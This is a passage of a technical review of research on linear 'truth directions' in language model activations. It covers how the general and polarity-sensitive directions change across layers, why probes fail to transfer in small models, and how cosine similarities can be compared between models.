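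With only six topics, some concentration of variance would occur by chance. If every dataset had its own unrelated truth direction of equal strength, one component would explain about 17 per cent of the variance for the six affirmative datasets, as would two components for all twelve. The observed figures are well above that. Adding conjunctions, disjunctions and German statements did not produce a third large component. However, the two components explain only about 10 per cent of the variance in the activations before this processing, so most of the variation between statements is unrelated to either.

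Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations and trained a new direction on what was left. This direction still separated true from false statements about cities but failed on other topics. They conclude that the model also has features that correlate with truth only within a single topic, and they balanced the topics in their training data to keep these features out of t_G.

These features can make truth directions disagree even when the polarity is the same. Suppose each topic adds its own feature of length *f*, perpendicular to everything else. The cosine between the affirmative directions for two topics is then

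(*g*² + *p*²) / (*g*² + *p*² + *f*²).

With all three lengths equal, it is 0.67. It falls towards zero as the topic features get stronger but never becomes negative. In this extended model, topic-specific features can weaken transfer but cannot make a probe score backwards, so a score far below chance suggests something like t_P.

Compound statements may have additional structure beyond t_G and t_P. After removing both directions, Bürger and colleagues found that adding conjunctions to the training data restored transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics. When they kept t_G, this extra structure barely improved accuracy. They therefore claim only that truth occupies at least two dimensions, and accept that testing other kinds of statements could reveal more, which may differ between models.

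Their tests also covered few kinds of text and always used the activation at the end of the statement or reply. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on true and false statements transfer well to short conversations that end in a lie, but very poorly to longer ones where the lie comes earlier. So a direction that works across polarity and topic can evidently still fail when the falsehood comes earlier in the text.

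Bürger and colleagues ran similar analyses on five other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and name larger models as a subject for further work. They did not test whether changing t_G or t_P inside a running model changes its answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reproduced t_G in the chat version of Gemma-2-9b and obtained an AUROC of 0.98 even when the model was instructed to deceive, but AUROC measures only how well a direction classifies. Marks and Tegmark's interventions come closer to a causal test. Adding negated statements about cities to the probe's training data, which by this account brings its direction nearer to t_G, made the direction more effective at changing a model's answers.

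## How do truth directions change from early to late layers?

Within a model, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are often nearly opposite in early layers and come to agree around the middle layers. In Bürger and colleagues' terms, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P dominates early and the general truth direction t_G dominates later. The depth of this change varies with the model and with how hard a statement is to check. Directions can also disagree at a layer where a probe separates true from false statements almost perfectly, so the most accurate probe is not always at the layer where the directions agree most.

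### Opposite, perpendicular, aligned

Marks and Tegmark used PCA to plot the activations of LLaMA-2-13B at a series of layers. In the earliest layers, the plots show no separation between true and false statements. Clear separation appears quickly in the early middle layers, and somewhat later for conjunctions, which require the model to combine two facts.

When cities and negated cities are plotted together, true statements first separate from false ones in opposite directions for the two datasets. These directions are roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and align in later layers. The directions for number comparisons went from opposite in the 13B model to shared in the 70B model. Here the shift happens across the layers of a single model, so differences in size or training data can't explain it.

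Marks and Tegmark suggest that close association dominates the early layers and a more abstract concept, which matches truth in both datasets, dominates the later ones. As with the comparison of model sizes, the plots can't show whether the later layers compute a new concept or only give more weight to an existing one.

### A probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues replaced the pictures with measurements. They trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their main model, on nine tasks that take different amounts of work to check:

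| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain facts | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated facts | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Conjunctions | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany (shortened). |
| Two-city counts | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| Five-city counts | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
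| Six-city double counts | Exactly 2 of six listed cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece (shortened). |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

Each task has between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, half of them true, and the probes were trained on 70 per cent of the statements. The first six tasks draw on the same knowledge of which country a city is in, so gaps in that knowledge can't explain a difference between them. False equations are wrong by at most ten, so a probe can't identify them by an implausibly large or small result.

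From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain facts was almost perfect on unseen plain facts. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probe scored negated facts almost exactly backwards, before recovering in the middle layers. Tests on plain facts alone would have shown almost no difference between layer 4 and the middle layers.

Poulis and colleagues also compared the directions for a single task across layers. For plain facts, negated facts, conjunctions and two-city counts, the directions differ among early layers but are similar among late layers, with a sharp change in the middle layers. Some resemblance between neighbouring layers is expected because each layer only adds to a running sum, so the sharp change is more informative than the late stability. Arithmetic and the longer counts showed weaker convergence.

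### How t_G overtakes t_P

To explain the reversal, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance lies along t_P and t_G at each layer. In Bürger and colleagues' model, the variance along each direction is proportional to the square of its length. If the two directions are perpendicular, the variance shares can therefore stand in for the squared lengths in the cosine formula. At layer 7, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions should be about

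(0.10 − 0.38) / (0.10 + 0.38) ≈ −0.58.

The same calculation at layer 12 gives zero:

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | −0.58 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | 0 |
| 16 | smaller than t_G's | larger than t_P's | positive |

These cosines are derived from the model rather than measured directly, but they fit the transfer results. At layer 7, t_P is almost twice as long as t_G. In the worked example with t_P exactly twice as long, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.03 on negated ones, close to what Poulis and colleagues found. The cosines also follow the same sequence as Marks and Tegmark's plots, from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

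Between layers 7 and 12, t_G's share more than triples while t_P's falls only slightly. The directions therefore move closer mainly because t_G gains weight, and t_P fades afterwards. These are shares of a total that may change from layer to layer, so they do not give absolute lengths. Together, the two directions account for less than half of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and about two thirds at layer 12, so much of the early signal must lie elsewhere, perhaps in features specific to one topic.

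Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transition, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues had chosen layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the scatter within each group. That criterion gives distance along t_P and t_G equal weight, so it can select a layer where the two are balanced. If they had looked only at layer 7 or at a late layer, one direction would have seemed much more important than the other.

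This conclusion weakens the claim that truth needs two dimensions at every layer, but it is consistent with a general truth direction, since t_G becomes more prominent after layer 12.

Poulis and colleagues are less convincing when they write that probes in the early layers mainly capture sentence polarity and that the model has not yet computed the truth direction. A probe trained only on affirmative statements has no examples of "not" to learn from. Even if it did detect "not", it would give all negated statements similar scores, and its AUROC on them would be near 0.5 instead of 0. An AUROC near 0 means that the early activations already reflect whether the city and the country belong together. The truth direction's share of the variance, 0.10, is small but not zero, and in the worked example t_G still had an AUROC of 0.92 when it was half as long as t_P. The variance shares alone don't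 show how well t_G would classify statements at layer 7.

### Could wording alone cause the reversal?

A classifier can get the labels backwards without access to a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and short phrases in the larger-than statements, then tested it on the smaller-than statements. Its accuracy was 0.00 because a statement that begins with "Ninety-eight is" is nearly always true in the first dataset and false in the second.

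Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe scored 0.07 accuracy on the same test in LLaMA-2-13B and 0.55 in LLaMA-2-70B. The 13B probe thus reversed the labels almost as completely as a probe based on wording alone would. The 70B result also weakens the case for a common direction for number comparisons, because a probe trained on one dataset did barely better than guessing on the other.

Wording is a weaker explanation for the city results. Nothing in the words "Paris" and "France" shows that they belong together, and each country is as common in the false statements as in the true ones. A probe that is almost perfect on unseen city statements at layer 4 must therefore use a connection between city and country that the model has learned. This fits the two-step account of negation, in which the model retrieves the fact before it applies the "not".

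### Harder statements become readable later

Poulis and colleagues tested each probe on the task it was trained on. Probes for plain facts, negated facts, conjunctions and two-city counts scored almost perfectly in the early to middle layers, but probes for arithmetic and longer counts worked well only in much later layers. For one-step arithmetic, the AUROC was only about 0.65 at layer 12, while at layer 25 the true and false equations formed visibly separate groups.

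Two-city counts probably behave like conjunctions because the model doesn't need to count. To check that exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France, it only has to confirm two facts. This shortcut doesn't work with three cities, and a probe trained and tested on such lists scored lower. Adding a fourth and fifth city made little further difference, so the need to count seems to matter more than the length of the list.

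Arithmetic may become readable only in later layers because the model computes the result there. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters detect errors in short arithmetic word problems. The models computed the results mainly in higher layers but checked the solutions in lower and middle ones, largely with attention components that test whether the numbers in the text match. Adding activations from higher layers into lower ones made the models much better at detecting errors.

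This fits what Poulis and colleagues found. A model can't check whether 37 + 15 is 52 by matching numbers, because the correct answer appears nowhere else in the statement. It has to compute the sum first, and information that arises in a high layer can reach the full stop only in later layers. However, the two groups studied different models and kinds of problem, and neither traced these steps for single equations.

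Smaller differences in difficulty also shift the best layer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on fourteen datasets of conjunctions, disjunctions and more varied facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than for simple templates, and then fell slightly. In Gemma-2-9B, the accuracy of the TTPD classifier levelled off from layer 21, while that of ordinary logistic regression fluctuated from layer to layer.

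The directions do not all converge in late layers either. At layer 25, probes trained on plain facts worked well on negated facts and conjunctions but much worse on the five-city and six-city lists. A probe trained on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, while one trained on five-city counts reached 0.82. The activations therefore contain information about whether the longer counts are true, but mostly not along the direction that works for simpler statements. Some of that information may be specific to such lists, since Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can pick up features that only correlate with truth in one task.

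At the same layer, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred better to factual statements than to two-step arithmetic. Their average AUROC was 0.96 on plain facts, negated facts and conjunctions, but much lower on two-step arithmetic. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. One possible reason is that the model represents truth in a similar way across many subjects, but only when it can determine whether a statement is true. The plots support this, since true and false statements overlap heavily for two-step and three-step arithmetic even along the best direction the probe could find.

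### After the peak

For many facts, a single direction separates true from false statements best near the middle of the model and less well afterwards. Vicidomini measured this in 14 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of true and false statements from CounterFact, a collection of facts such as people's native languages and the makers of products. Separation peaked between about 36% and 63% of the way through the layers.

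Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately and adds the result to the residual stream. Vicidomini found truth directions in each component's contribution at the peak. In all 14 models, attention's contribution separated true from false better than the feed-forward block's. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the AUROC was 0.887 for attention and 0.814 for the feed-forward block.

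The next experiment switched off one component at a time in the three layers after the peak. Vicidomini replaced its contribution with zeros, left everything else running, and fitted a new truth direction at the end of the three layers. For five of the nine models in this test, the table gives the AUROC on entering the three layers and how much it had changed by the end of them:

| Model | AUROC on entering | Change, nothing switched off | Change without feed-forward | Change without attention |
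|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.831 | −0.038 | +0.015 | −0.093 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.691 | −0.140 | +0.053 | −0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | −0.045 | +0.062 | −0.192 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | −0.174 | +0.037 | −0.212 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.616 | −0.061 | +0.048 | −0.089 |

In all nine models, the AUROC fell across the three layers when nothing was switched off. With the feed-forward blocks switched off, it rose, ending 0.05 to 0.21 higher than in the unchanged model. Attention therefore continues to strengthen the signal after the peak, but the feed-forward blocks more than cancel the gain. Switching off attention lowered the AUROC relative to the unchanged model in eight models and raised it by a negligible 0.011 in the ninth.

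The feed-forward blocks might damage the truth signal by pushing true statements towards the false side, which would erase it. They could also move the signal to a new direction, or add other information that makes it harder to find. When the feed-forward blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B were switched off, a newly fitted direction gave an AUROC of 0.815 but the direction from the unchanged model gave only 0.757, so part of the recovered signal lay along a different direction.

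To measure erasure alone, Vicidomini split the feed-forward contribution into a part along the truth direction and a part perpendicular to it, and removed only the part along it. The AUROC rose in 17 of 18 tests across six models, by an average of 0.014 per block. Removing a random direction in the same way had no effect, so erasure does lower the AUROC, but only slightly. If the effects simply add up, erasure over three blocks would lower the AUROC by about 0.04, compared with an average fall of 0.08 across the three layers in the nine unmodified models.

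Removing the perpendicular part just after the peak lowered the later AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 in the three models where the feed-forward contribution turned most sharply against the truth direction. Later layers evidently convert some of the perpendicular part back into a signal along the truth direction.

Vicidomini also found that fitting directions layer by layer can mislead. A direction fitted to a layer's output is partly fitted to what that layer has just added, so the latest contribution tends to align with it. As a result, the feed-forward contribution appeared to point towards truth at the peak and away from it one layer later, and the same switch appeared at other layers when the direction came from those layers instead. With directions from earlier layers, which contain neither contribution, attention mostly pointed towards truth and the feed-forward blocks away from it. Two Granite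 models, which route each token through a changing selection of feed-forward blocks, did not follow this pattern consistently.

After the peak, the strongest single direction becomes less useful, but a probe that can use any direction can evidently still detect truth in late layers. Vicidomini measured the decline using only the strongest direction in the differences between paired statements, on models that could correctly complete only 26 to 42 per cent of the tested facts. *DePass* (2025) instead trained a logistic regression classifier at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy rose with depth and often exceeded 90 per cent in the middle to late layers.

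Combining layers adds little for simple facts. When Vicidomini gave classifiers information from all layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUROC differed from that of the best single layer by between −0.015 and +0.019. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Imezadelajara and colleagues, 2026) reports larger benefits on reasoning and question-answering tests. A neural network trained on the changes in activations from each layer to the next outperformed conventional single-layer probes. Its advantage over the same network trained on the activations themselves depended on the training data. When the training data was one set of science questions, the unmodified activations gave slightly better average transfer.

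### Readable truth and agreeing directions

Truth is readable at a layer if some probe can separate true from false statements of a given kind at that layer. Directions agree at a layer if a probe trained on one kind of statement also works on another. Even well past the early layers, truth can be readable at a layer where the directions don't agree.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested probes on negated statements about places in the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, before instruction tuning. At about two thirds of the models' depth, probes trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly, but probes trained on the affirmative versions usually ranked false negated statements above true ones. Laubrock reports sensitivities of −1.28 and −1.43 for the affirmative-trained probes, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16.

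Qwen2.5-1.5B shows the same gap at layer 14 of 28, where the direction from affirmative facts swaps true and false for negated ones, but the general direction classifies them well. Vicidomini chose this layer using only affirmative statements, so good separation of those statements at a layer does not ensure that the directions agree there.

In Laubrock's two models, training on example dialogues corrected the sign. The probe fitted to affirmative statements then had an AUROC of about 0.69 on negated ones in OLMo 2 and 0.98 in Apertus. The models' answers about negated statements improved too. To find the layers responsible, Laubrock joined the lower layers of the base model to the upper layers of the trained one. In OLMo 2, the hybrid still judged negated statements well with 8 base layers at the bottom, but the improvement vanished with 16. The important changes are therefore largely in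 layers 9 to 16, roughly where t_G overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This experiment measured answers, not truth directions, but it also suggests that the models combine a fact with its negation in the middle layers.

Low cosine similarity is also ambiguous, because two directions can be perpendicular when there is no truth signal. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared truth directions in four models for statements with and without an accompanying passage of text. They were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, where probes were also usually inaccurate. Their low similarity there need not mean that the models had two separate representations of truth, as it would in a layer where both directions classified well.

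The directions in Adarsh and colleagues' experiment moved much closer together in the middle layers but never coincided. They were closest near layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. For most datasets, the angle between them then stayed roughly constant. In every model except SmolLM3-3B, it grew again in the later layers for political fact-checks and for passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training.

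## Does failed transfer in a small model mean that the shared direction is missing?

Failed transfer alone does not mean that the shared direction is missing. A probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even though another direction at the same layer separates true from false in both. Bao and colleagues nevertheless infer from such failures that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and their experiment is the most direct evidence for that view. Finding one direction that works for both kinds of statement doesn't prove that the model has a shared representation of truth either, because almost any two directions have another between them that works for both to some extent.

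### The case for a missing direction

Bao and colleagues tested four Llama models and their chat versions on the same six topics that Bürger and colleagues used. For each topic, they trained a probe on affirmative statements, such as "The salmon is a fish", and tested it on negated statements about the same facts. The two sets differ only in wording, so a failure can't be due to the model knowing the facts in the test set less well.

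They used four kinds of probe: logistic regression, difference of means, a small neural network, and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. A probe passed a topic if its AUROC on the negated statements was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics passed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
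| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Chat version of Llama-3.1-70B | 6 |

The models are in order of general capability, as measured by standard benchmarks, and the number of passes rises with capability. For the chat version of Llama-2-13B and the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the weaker models themselves, and that a simple probe will find a truth direction if the model represents one distinctly.

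Their test on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights addresses a different concern, that probes might create the direction themselves. The highest AUROC was 0.58, within about one standard error of chance because the test set had only about 50 statements. But the test used only statements about animal classes, none of them negated, so it can't show whether different kinds of statement share a direction.

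### What a pass or a failure can mean

Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as passes, and scores of 0.49 and 0.01 both count as failures. But a failing score near 0.5 has a different explanation from one near 0.

If a model's affirmative and negated truth directions were unrelated, they would be roughly perpendicular, and the affirmative probe would score close to 0.5 on negated statements. Each topic would then have about an even chance of passing, and at least four of the six would pass 34 per cent of the time. Passing four topics is therefore weak evidence that the directions agree.

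If the directions were unrelated, each topic would be like a coin toss, and all six would fail only once in 64 times. Unrelated directions are therefore a poor explanation for Llama-2-7B's complete failure, although the topics aren't fully independent, since they all come from one model. The probes more likely scored consistently below chance, which requires a feature that both kinds of statement share but whose relation to truth reverses between them, as t_P's does. On this reading, the weakest models are better evidence for a strong t_P than for a missing t_G.

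The choice of layer also affects the count. Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, chosen by Bürger and colleagues' criterion. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong in the chat version. When the two are equally strong, a probe trained on affirmative statements scores near 0.5 on negated ones, and small differences between topics determine which topics pass.

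Something similar probably happened in Llama-2-13B. Bao and colleagues probed it at layer 13. Marks and Tegmark had found that its truth directions for cities and negated cities were roughly perpendicular at layer 12 and aligned in later layers. Both models would probably have passed on more topics if they had been probed a few layers deeper.

In Llama-2-7B, the criterion for choosing a layer had a clear peak only for Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that this model may represent truth separately for each subject. However, the criterion compares the distance between true and false statements with the scatter across all dimensions, so it can miss a clean separation along one direction. Suppose activations scatter equally across 4,096 dimensions, and the true and false averages lie four standard deviations apart along one direction. The ratio is then about 0.001, too small to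 notice on a plot, but a probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.998. Real scatter is less even, but a flat curve across layers is still poor evidence that a direction is absent.

### Why four probes can share one blind spot

Four kinds of probe agreed, so it's unlikely that one badly chosen method caused the failures. The training data could still be the cause, because all four probes learned from affirmative statements only.

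In Bürger and colleagues' model, truth shifts an affirmative activation by t_G + t_P in one direction or the other. Only the sum of the two affects the training data. Three imaginary models with the same sum, (2, 2), show how much this leaves open:

| t_G | t_P | Affirmative direction | Negated direction | AUROC of the affirmative probe on negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | near 1 |
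| (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | near 0 |

The near-perfect and near-zero scores assume tight clusters. All three models have identical activations for affirmative statements, so no probe trained on those statements can distinguish the models. The second model has a truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements, but the probe trained on affirmative statements still does no better than chance on negated ones.

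Bao and colleagues argue more convincingly from successful transfer than from failed transfer. If even a simple probe transfers from affirmative to negated statements, the model itself must have done most of the processing that relates the two. But failed transfer doesn't show that the model hasn't related them. Probes also agree least in the models where their agreement matters most to the argument. In Llama-2-7B and the base version of Llama-2-13B, the choice of probe still made a noticeable difference to the scores.

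Mixing negated statements into the training data is the natural remedy, and Levinstein and Herrmann tried it with little success. Their LLaMA-30B has 33 billion parameters, so failed transfer is not confined to small models. But the mixture was very uneven, with about 16,000 affirmative statements and only 550 negated ones. If a fraction *q* of the training statements are negated, and half of each kind are true, the difference of means points along

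t_G + (1 − 2*q*) t_P.

An even mixture removes t_P completely. With 550 negated statements, *q* is about 0.03 and the direction keeps 93 per cent of t_P. Levinstein and Herrmann used neural-network probes, which may not follow this formula, but so few negated examples could do little to correct them. They also used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of 60, well past the middle layers where the directions for simple facts converge in other models. Their result is therefore weak evidence that LLaMA-30B lacks a shared direction.

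### A small model that fails the test

Qwen2.5-1.5B is smaller than any model that Bao and colleagues tested. It clearly fails by their standard, because Vicidomini's affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones.

But the general direction, the sum of the affirmative and negated directions, scored 0.954 on the same negated facts. Vicidomini kept all versions of each fact together when splitting the data, so no test fact appeared in the training data in any form.

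The result shows that a very small model can contain a usable common direction even when transfer fails. But the general direction's training data included negated statements about other facts, while the affirmative direction's did not. The comparison therefore shows that better training data fixes the classification, but not whether the model itself treats the two kinds of truth as the same.

### Common directions come cheaply

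Take two directions of length 1, *u* and *v*, with cosine similarity *c*. Their sum points along the line halfway between them, called the bisector. The sum has length √(2 + 2*c*), and its dot product with either direction is 1 + *c*. The cosine between the bisector and each direction is therefore

(1 + *c*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*) / 2).

The cosine between each direction and their bisector is positive unless the two directions are exactly opposite. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the two directions, which gives each a cosine of 0.54 with the bisector. Two directions can therefore be more than 90 degrees apart and still both have a clearly positive cosine with their bisector.

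How well the bisector classifies depends on the scatter. If both kinds of statement had round scatter and an AUROC of 0.981 along their own directions, the bisector would have an AUROC of 0.87 on both, without any further assumption about shared truth. Vicidomini's score is higher, at 0.954. But the same assumptions predict 0.19 for the affirmative direction on negated statements, and the actual score was 0.079, further from the chance level of 0.5. The real activations evidently separate more cleanly than these assumptions imply, so a shared truth feature isn't needed to explain the bisector's extra accuracy.

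A model with no such feature can reproduce the measured cosine exactly. Suppose it has three perpendicular features:

- One tracks whether the claim would be true without any "not". It has strength 1 and reverses for negated statements.
- One tracks truth in affirmative statements only, with strength 1.19.
- One tracks truth in negated statements only, also with strength 1.19.

The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is then −1 / (1 + 1.19²), or about −0.41. Adding the two directions cancels the reversing feature and leaves the other two. The resulting direction separates true from false in both kinds of statement, although this imaginary model has no feature that tracks truth in both.

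With more datasets, the effect gets weaker but does not disappear. The average of *K* perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of 1/√*K* with each of them. The next table assumes that every dataset has its own unrelated truth direction, along which the true and false averages are 4 units apart, with a round scatter of 0.5:

| Unrelated datasets in training | Cosine of the average with each direction | AUROC on the training datasets | AUROC on a new unrelated dataset |
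|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Activations with thousands of dimensions can easily hold six perpendicular directions, so a single probe trained on six datasets could label all six almost perfectly by adding up six unrelated patterns. Such a probe might be good enough for a lie detector used only on those six kinds of sentence, but on any other kind it would do no better than chance.

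### New kinds of statement

The last column of the table suggests that the most useful test is to try a jointly trained probe on statements unlike any in its training data. How the statements should differ depends on the question in dispute. Vicidomini held out facts, so the probe could not rely on particular facts, but its training data still included both sentence forms. Bürger and colleagues' general direction also worked on topics they had left out, but a model with one truth direction for all affirmative statements and another for all negated ones would pass that test too.

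Bürger and colleagues found that a truth direction trained on affirmative and negated statements in LLaMA3-8B also distinguished true from false conjunctions, disjunctions and comparisons of numbers.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained probes on simple affirmative and negated statements together, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions about the same facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe passed, though they did worse on disjunctions for three of the topics. Probes trained the same way also transferred to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In this model, they were generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than probes trained on MMLU answers.

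So Llama-3.1-8B, which failed two topics in the negation test, has a truth direction that works well beyond its training sentences. The choice of layer and the one-sided training data explain its failures much better than a missing direction does.

Across all eight models, transfer to conjunctions and disjunctions again improved with capability. This supports Bao and colleagues' view more strongly than the negation test does, because one-sided training data can't explain the improvement. But a weaker model may have trouble combining two facts with "and" or "or" even if it represents the truth of each one in a shared way. The test facts also appear in the training data, so features specific to one topic could raise the scores.

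It is still unknown whether Llama-2-7B has a shared truth direction. Finding a direction that separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements would not settle this if the direction was trained on both kinds, because it could be a compromise between two unrelated directions.

### Strength compared with other components

If the affirmative and negated directions are unrelated and equally long, half their sum and half their difference have the same length. The least-squares fit then gives t_G and t_P equal strength, even though neither need be a real feature of the model. The equal shares of truth-related variance that Poulis and colleagues found at layer 12 are therefore not evidence for a shared truth direction.

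Unequal shares are more informative. At layer 7, t_P's share was almost four times t_G's, which suggests that affirmative and negated statements share a feature whose sign flips between them. By layer 16, t_G was stronger, so the truth directions for the two kinds of statement had a positive cosine and a common component that points towards truth in both. The directions are therefore related at that layer, but their common component may cover only affirmative and negated statements about cities. Testing new kinds of statement is still the better way to find out how widely a truth direction is shared.

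In smaller models, a weak t_G from a single collection of sentences is compatible with both explanations. If several separate collections gave nearly the same weak t_G, it would be hard to argue that the direction was missing. If each collection gave a different one, t_G would be just an average.

### Transfer at every layer

Failed transfer at one layer does not show that the whole model lacks a shared direction. Probes trained on affirmative statements should fail to transfer at every layer if there is no shared direction, but should fail in early layers and succeed in later ones if the direction forms partway through, as happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

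Poulis and colleagues report consistently strong transfer among plain facts, negated facts and conjunctions in all three other chat models they probed, including Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2b. Gemma-2-2b has 2.1 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Llama-2-7B. A small model can evidently pass the negation test, so Llama-2-7B should be probed at other layers before anyone concludes from its failures at one layer that it has no shared direction.

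A probe trained only on affirmative statements can miss the general truth direction, t_G, even when applied at every layer. If the probe fails to transfer in early layers, t_G may not have formed yet, or it may be present but weaker than the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P. Training a second probe at each layer on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, then testing it on new sentence forms, would distinguish these two cases.

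### Changing the activations

Bao and colleagues say they don't know whether their directions affect the models' outputs. Interventions could test this, and could also show whether a direction is a shared feature or a compromise between separate ones.

Suppose a model labels affirmative and negated statements as true or false. If it relies on one shared truth feature, adding t_G should move its answers towards "true" for both kinds. If t_G is only the sum of two separate features, each part should affect only one kind of statement. Researchers could check this by adding the affirmative-only and negated-only parts separately. It would be stronger evidence of a shared feature if adding t_G also changed answers about a kind of statement that wasn't used to find it.

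The size of the push needs care. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from larger-than statements alone moved the answers about Spanish translations more than the direction from larger-than and smaller-than together:

| Model | Test | Larger-than only | Both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | False to true | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 13B | True to false | 0.79 | 0.53 |
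| 70B | False to true | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 70B | True to false | 1.01 | 1.03 |

They call the lower 13B scores surprising, because adding the second dataset had made the probe more accurate on the same translations.

One likely reason is that the combined direction was much shorter in the 13B model than in the 70B model, so adding it changed the 13B model's activations much less. With the difference of means, Marks and Tegmark's scaling rule amounts to adding the whole difference between the average activations for true and false statements. In the 13B model, the two datasets separate in opposite directions, so combining them cancels most of that difference. For example, the average of two vectors of length 1 has length 0.32 if their cosine is −0.8 and 0.95 if it is 0.8.

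If so, the 13B model's low scores do not show that the shared part of the direction has no influence on its answers. Some of the apparent gain from 13B to 70B may also come from the larger push. Testing several push sizes and comparing directions at equal length would separate how strongly a model represents the shared direction from how much its answers depend on it.

### What each explanation predicts

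A shared direction might be absent from every layer, form only in later layers, or already be present at the probed layer but weaker than t_P. In the table, a joint probe is trained on an even mixture of affirmative and negated statements.

| Test | Absent from every layer | Forms only in later layers | Present but outweighed by t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative probe on negated statements at the probed layer | About 0.5 or lower | About 0.5 or lower | Below 0.5 |
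| Joint probe on new affirmative and negated statements at the probed layer | Can be high | Can be high | High if the scatter is small |
| Joint probe on new sentence forms | Near 0.5 at every layer | Near 0.5 early, high later | Above 0.5 already at the probed layer |
| t_G from separate collections of sentences | Differs between collections at every layer | Differs early, agrees later | Agrees already at the probed layer |
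| Affirmative probe on negated statements at every layer | No reliable transfer | Fails early, succeeds later | Succeeds only where t_G outweighs t_P |
| Adding t_G to the activations, if the model uses the direction | No consistent effect on new sentence forms | Consistent effect in later layers only | Consistent effect already at the probed layer |

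## Can truth directions be compared fairly between models of different width and depth?

One cosine similarity from each model is not enough for a fair comparison. A model's width, meaning the number of dimensions in its activation vectors, changes how large a cosine can arise by chance, and sampling noise lowers the cosine between any two estimated directions. The choice of layer, token and prompt can also change the result by as much as the trends researchers want to measure.

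### Chance and sampling noise

The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. That standard deviation is about 0.033 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, and 0.011 in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 8,192. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations from zero in the small model, which could easily be chance, but 4.5 in the large one.

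Real activations don't use all their dimensions equally. Ying and colleagues estimated that their Llama-3.3-70B data had fewer than 200 effective dimensions. If noise spread evenly over 100 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.1, nine times the value for 8,192 dimensions. Shuffling the true and false labels and refitting both directions shows the actual chance level for a given model and dataset.

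Sampling noise affects large cosines too. Each truth direction comes from a limited number of statements, and another sample would give a slightly different one. If the errors in two directions are independent, they leave the dot product unchanged on average but make both vectors longer, so the cosine shrinks towards zero. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard formula for this effect on correlations, and it carries over to cosines:

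observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(*r*_A *r*_B).

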